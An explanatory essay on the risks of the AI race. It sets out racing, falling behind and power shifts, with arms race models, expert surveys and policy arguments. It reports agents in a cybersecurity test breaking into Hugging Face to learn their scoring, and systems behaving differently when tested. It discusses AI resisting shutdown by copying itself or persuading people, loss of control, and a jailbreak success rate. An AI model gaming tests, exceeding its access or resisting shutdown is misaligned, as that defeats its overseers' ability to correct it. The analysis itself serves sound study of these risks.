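# Is the Race Itself or the Shift in Power the Main Danger of AI Competition?

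## Three dangers that the word "race" runs together

A few American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to win customers and staff. The United States and China are also competing to build it, for the economic and military power it may bring. Journalists and officials call both contests "the AI race". Many of the people taking part believe that the race could end in catastrophe, but they disagree about what would cause it.

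The disagreement became public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the advance of their systems for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced similar views. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, agreed that AI companies should answer for what they create, but said it was important to stay ahead of China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, went further, saying that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium and that the companies can regulate themselves. Qi (2026) reported these remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The Chinese experts Qi quotes saw no real quarrel among the Americans, because they considered slowing down and pressing on to be two ways of containing China and keeping American technological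 dominance.

The Global Times has its own reasons to print that, but the reaction points to a danger that the argument in Washington tends to leave out. Amodei worries about what haste does to safety, while Bessent and Johnson worry about who ends up with more power. An official in Beijing could believe that the Americans build carefully and mean well, and still find a widening American lead intolerable (an American official would presumably feel the same about a Chinese one). *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, presents the usual choice between caution and defeat in its title. That choice leaves out the possibility that a war breaks out because one side expects to lose the race.

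### Two countries and three ways to come to grief

The word "race" covers three dangers. Racing danger is the harm that comes from competing, whoever wins, as the competitors do less safety work, act more hastily and become more hostile. The danger of falling behind is harm to one side, or to the world, because a rival gains the greater power. The danger of the shift itself is the risk that an expected change in relative power leads to war, whoever would gain from the change.

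Suppose that two neighbouring countries, Arden and Brill, can both build powerful AI and remain level with each other throughout. Each cuts its testing so that it can release a new system every few months and not fall behind. One day a system that Brill's engineers barely tested takes down the electricity grid that both countries share. People die because of the rush, even though neither country had gained on the other or attacked it.

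Now suppose that Arden never competes. Brill takes ten years over its system, tests everything, and builds AI that does what its makers intend, which is to turn Arden into a dependency. Arden's government sees that resistance is hopeless and accepts Brill's terms, so Arden loses its independence even though nobody rushed and there was no war.

Now suppose that Brill's leaders are also decent people who would have shared the gains. Arden's generals cannot know that, let alone who will govern Brill in twenty years, but they do know that by next year Arden will be unable to defend itself. So they bomb Brill's data centres this spring, and the war that follows ruins both countries, although Brill had cut no corners and would have harmed no one.

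In practice, the dangers reinforce one another. Rivals race in large part because they fear falling behind, and racing makes the shift in power happen sooner. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) traces one such loop, starting from China's 2017 national AI plan and talk of a worldwide shift of power towards the East. People who think Chinese predominance is bad on moral or political grounds will count that shift as a risk in itself. The paper points out that even people who are indifferent to the shift may have reason to worry, because the others' alarm can add to the sense that an arms race is under way.

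The ranking of these dangers matters because a policy that reduces one can worsen another. A country that slows down alone gets more time for safety work but may hand its rival the lead. If it sprints instead, it guards against domination by the rival but gives the rival more reason to strike early. A slowdown on both sides would reduce the haste but might lock in a gap that the trailing country cannot accept. It is also unclear how much a country gives up by slowing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers, some six or seven months behind, learn so much from American models that they would slow down too, contrary to the common intuition that China would keep its present speed and eventually take the lead.

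### The vocabulary of rivalry

Much of the argument uses terms from international relations. In that field, anarchy means that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or protect the weak, not that there is disorder. Two countries that have been at peace for a century still live in anarchy, because neither could turn to a higher authority if the other attacked.

Anarchy creates the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if no state wants conquest. One possible result is an arms race, in which rivals quickly build up military capability in response to each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI makes the dilemma harder to manage in at least one respect. Governments can count planes and missiles,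 but estimates of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong. A government that cannot measure its rival's progress may well assume the worst.

The balance of power is the distribution of power among states. The phrase also names the theory that states combine or arm to stop any one of them from dominating. Under that theory, an American or a Chinese lead in AI would provoke resistance, and the leading country's character would matter less than its strength.

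Resistance can go as far as war, which may be preventive or pre-emptive. A state fights a preventive war when it attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. It fights a pre-emptive war when it believes that an enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Israel feared what Iraq might do years later. A general who fires because the enemy is already fuelling its missiles is pre-empting. Arden's attack on Brill was preventive, since Brill had no plans to attack anyone. AI could plausibly encourage both kinds of war. The prospect of a rival's lead is a motive for preventive war, and Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

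Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, though usage varies, and Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Some researchers think the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI that is good at AI research would help build its own successor, which would be even better at building the next one. They call a runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion.

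If one country went through an intelligence explosion well before any other, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power so large that no rival or coalition could resist it. That would go beyond winning an ordinary arms race because, as Rendall and colleagues put it, international relations could pass from anarchy to hierarchy, with a single state on top. The rest of the argument depends partly on whether AI can confer such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon as a doubter. He expects that countermeasures could defend nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

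Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. In the worst case, the AI system would then become the dominant power, and the country that built it would have won nothing. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as a danger separate from being overtaken or triggering a war. It fits more naturally under racing danger, because haste makes it more likely and it harms the winner too. But a developer with no competitors could also lose control of its system through error, so the race accounts only for the risk that haste adds.

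### Companies have a government above them

*Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion article in the Indian business newspaper Mint, gives three reasons for American AI companies to keep up with one another. Many in the industry believe that the first company with a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead. The heads of the companies do not trust each other with that much power, and they all fear that China will catch up. The article questions whether any lead would be permanent, because the leading company keeps changing and the companies can hire each other's workers.

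A contest between companies differs from one between countries. When a company falls behind, its investors lose money and its engineers may go to work for the winner, but it has no army to stop its rival before the rival wins. If a competitor steals from it or sabotages its computers, it can sue. Most importantly, Congress can require every company to pass the same safety test, so that a company that takes its time doesn't lose customers to one that skips the test. Between companies, then, the danger of racing is fully present, but the danger of the shift in power hardly arises unless the winner grows strong enough to ignore the government.

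Regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom on safety inside a country, Rendall and colleagues observe, but this is hard to do beyond its borders. Countries have no legislature above them. OpenAI and Anthropic say that they have slowed down voluntarily, and *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*, an article in the Spanish technology outlet Xataka, reports that both now want rules for the rest of the industry, with Amodei asking Congress for laws. Those laws would not bind Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, advises the Chinese state on AI strategy, and told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first.

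The two contests are also connected. Johnson, who helps make the law that could restrain American companies, argues against a moratorium because of China. Competition between states can thus weaken the one advantage of competition between companies, which is that someone is able to regulate it. This can happen even if the foreign competitor is racing less hard than people suppose. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all, at least judging by what it says and does in public.

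### Where researchers draw the line

Political scientists have separated some of these risks for years. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes between the risk that rivals will attack a state to stop it from gaining power and the risk inherent in developing a dangerous technology. Its example of inherent risk is the anthrax outbreak caused by a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, where the deaths had nothing to do with who was ahead. The paper then formally models how competitors trade safety for speed, leaving out the risk of attack. That is reasonable in a theoretical model, but it means we can learn little about one danger from a result about the other.

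Opinion researchers also ask about AI risks separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed registered American voters and AI experts on the likelihood and impact of 18 separate risks. Voters generally thought AI risks were more likely and more harmful than experts did, and they wanted slower development. Both groups preferred international oversight to control by national governments or companies. The survey came out in June 2024, so its results are dated.

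Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide newer estimates for two risks that bear directly on the race. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which the experts could read each other's anonymous reasons and revise their ratings. "Competitive dynamics" meant that developers or states rush and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" meant that AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups. The experts estimated that if organisations and governments carried on as before, there was a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would lead to catastrophe by 2030, and an 18.0% chance that power centralization would. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage would count as a catastrophe. The margins of error are about five points either way, so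 the two estimates are effectively tied.

When the experts imagined that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, while the one for power centralization fell only to 11%. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a high starting point has more room to fall, but that cannot explain the difference here, since competitive dynamics started lower and fell further. Perhaps the experts think it easier to restrain haste than to spread power out. This comparison isn't strong evidence, though, because different experts will have pictured different precautions. The power centralization category also covers rich companies and elites, so it is a poor proxy for the danger from a rival state.

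Neither category covers a war that a state starts because it fears decline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* comes closer. It surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, and 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. But a practitioner could expect this because automated weapons leave commanders less time to think, without considering which country was gaining on the other.

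There are roughly four views on AI competition. One is that the race itself is the main danger, because haste can ruin the winner along with everyone else. Another is that falling behind a rival is worse, because of what the rival might do with the power. A third, which draws on the theory of preventive war, is that a shift in power is dangerous whoever gains. Sceptics think the race and the shift both matter less than the others fear, because AI will change the world too gradually or spread too quickly from one country to the next.

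## The view that the race itself is the main danger

People who hold this view think that competition can ruin a country even if it wins, and even if none of the competitors wanted a quarrel. The idea predates AI. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War broke out, wrote afterwards that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during that war, expressed much the same idea in a pair of equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the equations' place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics. Most analysts since have started from them, including those who disagree with them.

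### Richardson's equations

Let x be the amount of arms that Arden has and y the amount that Brill has. Richardson wrote the speed at which each amount grows as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Arden arms faster when Brill has more arms, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. It arms more slowly when it already has a lot, because arms are expensive and tiring to keep up, and *a* measures that fatigue. The last term, *g*, is grievance, the rate at which Arden would start to arm if neither country had any weapons. It is positive if Arden holds an old grudge and negative if Arden is content. The corresponding terms for Brill are *l*, *b* and *h*.

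Arms stop growing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). Whether the countries settle there depends on whether fatigue outweighs reaction (ab > kl). Grievances don't affect this condition, so two countries with mild grievances can race without limit if they react strongly to each other, and even two that hate each other will settle if their fatigue is strong enough.

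Suppose k = l = 0.5, g = h = 10, and both countries start with nothing. If a = b = 0.6, then ab is 0.36 and kl is 0.25, so they settle. Each country has 63 units after ten years and 86 after twenty, and approaches 100, where a reaction of 50 and a grievance of 10 balance a fatigue of 60. If a = b = 0.4, ab is only 0.16, and each country has 172 units after ten years, 639 after twenty and 1,909 after thirty. The countries are no more hostile in the second case than in the first, but they tire less easily.

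Goodwill doesn't always help either. If a and b stay at 0.4 but both countries are content, with g = h = −10, the resting point becomes 100 units each, and it is unstable. If both start at 90 they disarm, but if both start at 110 they race, although neither has anything against the other. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, quotes Richardson's opinion that much of what people blame as aggression is really defensiveness.

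Richardson tested the equations on defence spending before 1914. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He treated the two alliances as alike, counted trade between them as a sort of negative armament, and plotted each year's increase against the total. The four points lay close to a straight line, as they should if the equations hold. By his estimate, the goodwill between the alliances would have offset about £195 million of spending, so their 1909 budgets were only slightly above the level at which spending would start to escalate.

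The fit rests on only four points, and Smith notes that the same growth could come from arms makers and ministries pushing up budgets at home without regard to the enemy, or from two countries arming against a third. Later researchers have found only limited statistical evidence that rivals' spending follows such stable equations. Spending by India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both went nuclear. Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They show that a race can happen without either side having bad intentions, but not that any particular race happened that way.

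In one of Richardson's variations, each country reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. The race then always settles, however strong the reaction, because the reaction weakens as the countries draw level. A runaway race requires each side to fear the other's arms even when it has just as many itself. But expense, which restrains the race in Richardson's model, may not restrain AI. A battleship costs money every year and earns none, whereas an AI system brings in revenue and investors, who fund the next one. If a and b are small for that reason, even moderate fear could cause a runaway race.

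### Fear or ambition

The countries in Richardson's model don't consider what their rivals want. The political scientist Robert Jervis considered what happens when countries do, but misjudge it, and he contrasted two models. In the spiral model, both states want only to be safe, but each takes the other's weapons as a sign of hostility and arms in reply. Each then takes the other's response as proof that it was right. Threats make matters worse and reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so concessions encourage it and firmness keeps the peace. People usually cite Europe before 1914 as an example of the spiral and the Munich agreement of 1938 as a failure of deterrence.

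The models give opposite advice, and a government often can't tell which one fits its situation. Those who most fear the race tend to see a spiral between Washington and Beijing, or at least the beginnings of one. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They also observe that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the early nuclear age, and that Washington has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If China isn't racing, an American sprint could prompt it to start.

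But Rendall and colleagues may have misjudged Beijing. They rely on what China says and does in public, and a government that planned to surprise its rival would look much the same. If China were secretly racing, restraint towards it would be the mistake that the deterrence model warns of.

Charles Glaser, another political scientist, offers a way to avoid the guessing. He asks when arming is rational, given what a state can know about its rival and how the rival is likely to respond. A state should arm if it can't defend itself otherwise or has good reason to think its neighbour is greedy, and the race that follows is more a symptom of a dangerous situation than a cause of it. The race itself does harm when a state arms more than its circumstances call for and ends up less safe than if it had held back. By that standard, opponents of an AI race have to show that racing would be a mistake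 even for a selfish country, not just that it would be frightening. The better opponents try to show this.

Sarah Kreps accepts much of Jervis's reasoning but would rather get through the years before AGI quickly, a conclusion that people who see the race as the main danger would dislike. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research institute RAND, she argues that uncertainty about a rival, and not just speed or power, makes relations between great powers unstable. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and they stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The years before AGI could be similarly uncertain. Once AGI exists, she suggests, leaders could use it to simulate how a rival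 would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so misread each other less.

Her case depends on governments being able to track each other's progress, for instance through published test results and the size of computing clusters. Racing makes that harder. Rendall and colleagues expect it to encourage secrecy, and Kreps concedes that a state may lose out if it opens up while its rival stays closed. She also assumed that full AGI was fifteen to thirty years away. If it is much closer, the murky period will be short even if nobody hurries.

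### How a race eats into safety

Ordinary arms races endanger people through the weapons. An AI race adds the danger of an accident with a system that its developers didn't take the time to make safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most discussions of this danger go back to. The model is simple enough to work through by hand.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is drawn at random, with all values between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so taking precautions lowers it. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

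A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the n teams are in the same position, they choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Would any team gain by cutting its safety by a small amount, ε?

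The cut raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. (The more that capabilities vary, the less often a small cut will decide the contest.) Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ. Against that, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

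se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. It also loses 0.01 in the half of cases it would have won anyway, an average loss of 0.005, so the two cancel out. With five teams at the same safety level, the gain is still 0.005, but the loss falls to 0.002, because a team's lower safety level hurts it only when it wins, which now happens a fifth of the time. All five teams therefore cut safety further, until it reaches 0.2.

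| With μ = 1 | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | Safety 0.5, disaster 50% | Safety 0.2, disaster 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | Safety 1, disaster 0% | Safety 0.4, disaster 60% |

Doubling μ has the same effect as halving the enmity. Safety never falls quite to zero, because as everybody cuts corners, the winner's AI becomes more likely to go wrong, and there's less point in beating a rival to it.

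This is a mistake in Glaser's sense. At an enmity of 1, if all five teams chose complete safety, each would have a one-in-five chance of a success worth 1, an expected value of 0.2. Racing reduces that to 0.04, a loss of four fifths even by the standards of people who think a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe.

This result depends on several assumptions. Each team chooses once, on its own, with no regulator and no way to bargain. There is one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a team can try to outrun its rival but never attack it, and they leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph, whose inclusion would increase the danger. They find that a disaster is least likely when nobody knows how capable anyone is, which casts doubt on Kreps's hope that openness would calm the race.

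The model's most questionable assumption is the minus sign in c − s, which means that each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. In practice, some precautions make a product better. Customers don't want a coding assistant that deletes their files, so a company can make money by preventing that. But buyers reward the kind of safety they can notice. A one-in-a-hundred chance that a system slips out of its makers' control in three years won't show up in a product trial, and reducing that chance still takes people and computers away from the next release. The minus sign is therefore probably wrong for much everyday safety work and about right for work to prevent loss of control, which matters most here.

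If enmity (e) is zero, every team chooses complete safety, however many teams there are. The race in this model is dangerous only because the teams mind losing, so the model doesn't support the idea that competition would be deadly among people who trusted one another. Anyone who argues that a rival's victory would be a calamity is in effect arguing for a higher e, and a higher e makes a disaster more likely.

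### What a nuclear arms race never threatened

Rendall and colleagues give the most recent full statement of the view. They see three risks in a race to superintelligence. Generals and diplomats have worried about two of them for centuries, being overtaken and setting off a war. The third, loss of control, is new, because a warhead has no goals and doesn't resist its owner.

The worry begins with the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train systems partly by rewarding them for results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator whose investigation Rendall and colleagues cite, judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test calculated their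 scores. Good behaviour in tests isn't fully reassuring, since current systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

None of that requires a race, but Rendall and colleagues argue that a race adds pressure at the worst time. Building AGI is quicker and easier without regard for safety, so a developer that ignores safety may well get there first. Competition also leaves less time to work on alignment, draws money and people away from it, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to help one another. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many parties can each take a dangerous step alone. The least cautious party then decides for them all, so one government that judges the risk to be small can go ahead however careful the others are.

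One reply is that superintelligence is too vague to plan for. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. Rendall and colleagues leave its size open, citing a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

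A more everyday objection is that people could always switch the system off. Rendall and colleagues reply that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, and that a superintelligence could copy itself to other computers or persuade someone not to shut it down. People would have to stop it before it became superintelligent, which is when a race makes stopping hardest.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks that haste would be dangerous even if AI systems never developed goals of their own. His chapter for Kreps and colleagues describes a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Automated systems on one side react to something that looks like an attack, the other side's systems respond in turn, and the fighting escalates beyond control before any leader understands what has happened. In earlier crises, people had at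 least a little time to telephone each other. Competition makes a flash war more likely because a military that keeps a human in every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and this disadvantage grows as rivals automate.

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated the decision to launch. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Those states would automate because they had fallen behind, so the danger would come partly from the shift in power and not only from the race.

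Brundage also expects companies to cut corners, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each said they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, little time is left to agree on standards.

### Does safety need the fastest systems?

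Advocates of racing have a good answer to this argument. They argue that researchers need powerful AI to study before they can learn to control it, and that advanced systems can do some of the safety research themselves. If so, slowing down would also slow safety work, and the world would reach each stage later but no better prepared.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, state this objection in full before they answer it. They accept that safety research may depend on advanced systems. But if a race doubles the speed of development, a better system replaces each generation of AI in half the time, and researchers have half as long to study that generation and use it for safety work. They reach each new level of capability having learned less than they would have at the slower pace. This assumes that safety teams get the same resources per month in both cases.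 A racing country might spend more on them, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to push most labour, human and artificial, into making systems more capable.

People who hold this view add that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. Following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, they compare the most capable AI a developer has built with the most capable AI it could handle safely. The developer can use tests and forecasts to learn when the first is about to overtake the second. But a developer that can't pause because of the race will release its next system even after learning that it is dangerous, so the test will have made no difference. A race therefore wastes some of the safety research that does get done.

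Solving alignment would not make the race safe either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, and alignment on its own deals only with takeover by a misaligned system. People could still misuse a perfectly obedient AI to seize power. A rival could start a war to stop its development. Many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or competition could lead people to hand over decisions gradually until they no longer controlled anything important. These dangers have to be addressed largely through laws, treaties and public debate, which don't move faster just because engineering does.

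Some advocates of racing argue that a lead would allow time for safety work. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States build up a healthy lead over China and then use part of it to work on alignment when the dangerous stage arrives. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes a lot. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and then either frighten Beijing into a safety agreement or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

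The hardest question for opponents of racing is what a country should do about a rival that races regardless. Most of the danger then exists whatever the country does, and holding back only adds the chance of defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it were certain that its rival would. They reply that no country has that certainty, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race because the rival has to assume the worst. This is a good argument while the rival is undecided, but a much weaker one once the rival has decided to race, and by then each country may sincerely believe that the other started the race.

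### Turning the case for racing against itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the premises of those who favor racing and ask what else follows from them. The premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Without these premises, states would have no reason to race. But Katzke and Futerman argue that the same premises imply that a state that races has to get past three dangers, any one of which could be worse than losing.

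The first is war. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, then a well-informed China has strong reason to stop the American project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman consider ways this might be avoided and find that each one undermines the plan. China might not grasp what is at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and America could slow down. The United States might hide its progress, but the building sites, power supplies and supply chains would probably reveal it. China might also choose not to attack because it expects to win, but then the race is too close for America to have the lead that Aschenbrenner was counting on to allow time for safety work. Espionage poses a similar problem, because America gains no lasting lead if China can steal the work, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

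If the racers are right that AI could give one state a decisive advantage, loss of control is a greater danger than if they are wrong, even if no war comes. For a state to gain that advantage, its AI would have to improve very fast, since rivals would keep pace with a gradual advance or interfere with it. The faster AI improves, the less time engineers have to adapt their methods of control. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army on Earth would also be worse than losing control of a weaker one.

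The last danger arises even if the AI obeys. Whoever commands a weapon that can overpower China can presumably overpower Congress too. The few people in charge of an American project would hold a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, and a project run in haste and secrecy would give the public little chance to constrain them. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy that some people hope it would protect.

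This argument is fairly strong against people who accept its premises, but weaker against those who don't. A government that wants better AI for growth or ordinary military strength, and expects no decisive advantage, can accept the argument and still pursue that aim, which Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish from a race to superintelligence. Someone could also accept the premises and still doubt that China would attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity, although they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Katzke and Futerman reply that an attacker might expect to keep a small strike from growing into a nuclear war. The attacker might be wrong, and the strike could then lead to one.

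They also raise the best objection to their own case with a numerical example. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also considers Chinese domination no better than a runaway AI. A state that cares only about its own survival will build, because 10% is the lower risk, even though doing so endangers all of humanity.

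They reply that the calculation leaves out other dangers and treats China's choice as fixed. Adding a 15% chance that China attacks the project raises the risk of ruin from building from 10% to 23.5%, above the 20% risk from holding back. And if American restraint made Chinese restraint likely enough to bring that 20% below 10%, holding back would be safer even without counting the risk of war. Both results depend on guesses about how Beijing would behave, and it is hard to know whether each side could trust the other to hold back.

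Katzke and Futerman present all this as a case against racing, but only part of it is about speed. China's motive for attacking would be the prospect of American superiority. A slow, careful American project would give China the same motive, as Brill's project did for Arden, and would also give China more time to act.

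## The view that falling behind a rival is the main danger

If even a slow and careful American project would alarm Beijing, Americans could conclude that they should stop trying to get ahead. Many conclude the opposite. They would rather alarm China than live in a world where China has the most powerful AI, and they regard the hazards of competing as the cost of preventing that. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

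1. Advanced AI will give great military and economic power to whoever has it.
2. The country that has it first can set terms that last.
3. An authoritarian winner would be far worse than a democratic one.
4. Someone will build the technology whatever any one country does.
5. So a democracy's first duty is to stay ahead.

The argument depends on three empirical claims that nobody can settle yet: that AI would bring that much power, that an early lead would last, and that others would build it anyway. The claim that an authoritarian winner would be worse is mostly a value judgement, though it also depends on a prediction about how each government would behave. The conclusion further depends on how much extra risk of an accident is acceptable to keep the wrong side from winning, a value judgement that advocates seldom spell out.

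### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in *The free world must prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He illustrated the value of a technological lead with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was twenty or thirty years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive.

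The coalition won with weapons it had already built and soldiers who had trained with them. A country with better AI would start with better designs but would still have to build the weapons. Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to turn those designs into millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, so his timetable depends on robotics advancing nearly as fast as software.

Aschenbrenner had a separate reason to think the winner's terms would last. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can mutiny or refuse to shoot. Machines that obey one leader would remove that limit, and with it most of the ways dictatorships have ended. He admitted that he didn't know what China's leaders intended. He didn't claim to know which values are right either, and favoured democracy because it leaves room to find and correct mistakes. People can share that judgement without thinking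 Americans are especially virtuous.

He also feared the race. He wrote that a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for safety and make it rush through the most dangerous period, while a two-year lead would give it time to stop and check its work. He thought a treaty was unrealistic while a few months' advantage might be decisive, because either side could secretly start a crash programme. He proposed that the United States wait until it was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

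Aschenbrenner compared this to the way the United States limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but the comparison is weaker than he suggests. The Soviet Union already had a large nuclear arsenal when it helped draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whereas China would have to rely on a promise from a country it could no longer resist.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected Washington to treat AI as a security emergency, but the policies that followed included commercial deals and looser export controls.

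### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes a more cautious version of this view through two possible worlds two years later. In one, Washington has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American AI leads by 12 to 24 months, the gap is growing, and democracies write the rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster than the United States does, in both its economy and its armed forces, and sells cheap AI to much of the world.

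The American lead was also roughly a few months when the paper came out, based on Anthropic's estimate of "at least several months". The paper's bad scenario is therefore a close contest rather than a Chinese victory. Anthropic argues that in such a contest companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. People who see the race as the main danger make the same argument. Anthropic proposes widening the lead, which only works if the leader then uses some of that lead to improve safety.

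Anthropic also dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. It expects a continuing contest for advantage, which is in tension with the premise that the first country to get there can set lasting terms. If the contest never ends, a country that is behind in 2028 can catch up in 2032. Anthropic answers that a lead reinforces itself, because better AI helps to build the next generation and attracts more allies and talent. But if that is true, the contest has something like a finish line, and the trailing country has good reason to fear it.

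Anthropic points to Xinjiang as evidence of how a Chinese winner would behave, because facial recognition and other surveillance already allow repression there on a scale that people alone could not achieve. As evidence of how careful Chinese developers are, it notes that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models. Those figures concern misuse and are weak evidence about which country would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence. Anthropic also competes with these developers and would gain from tighter restrictions on them, so the government's test results deserve more weight than Anthropic's scenarios.

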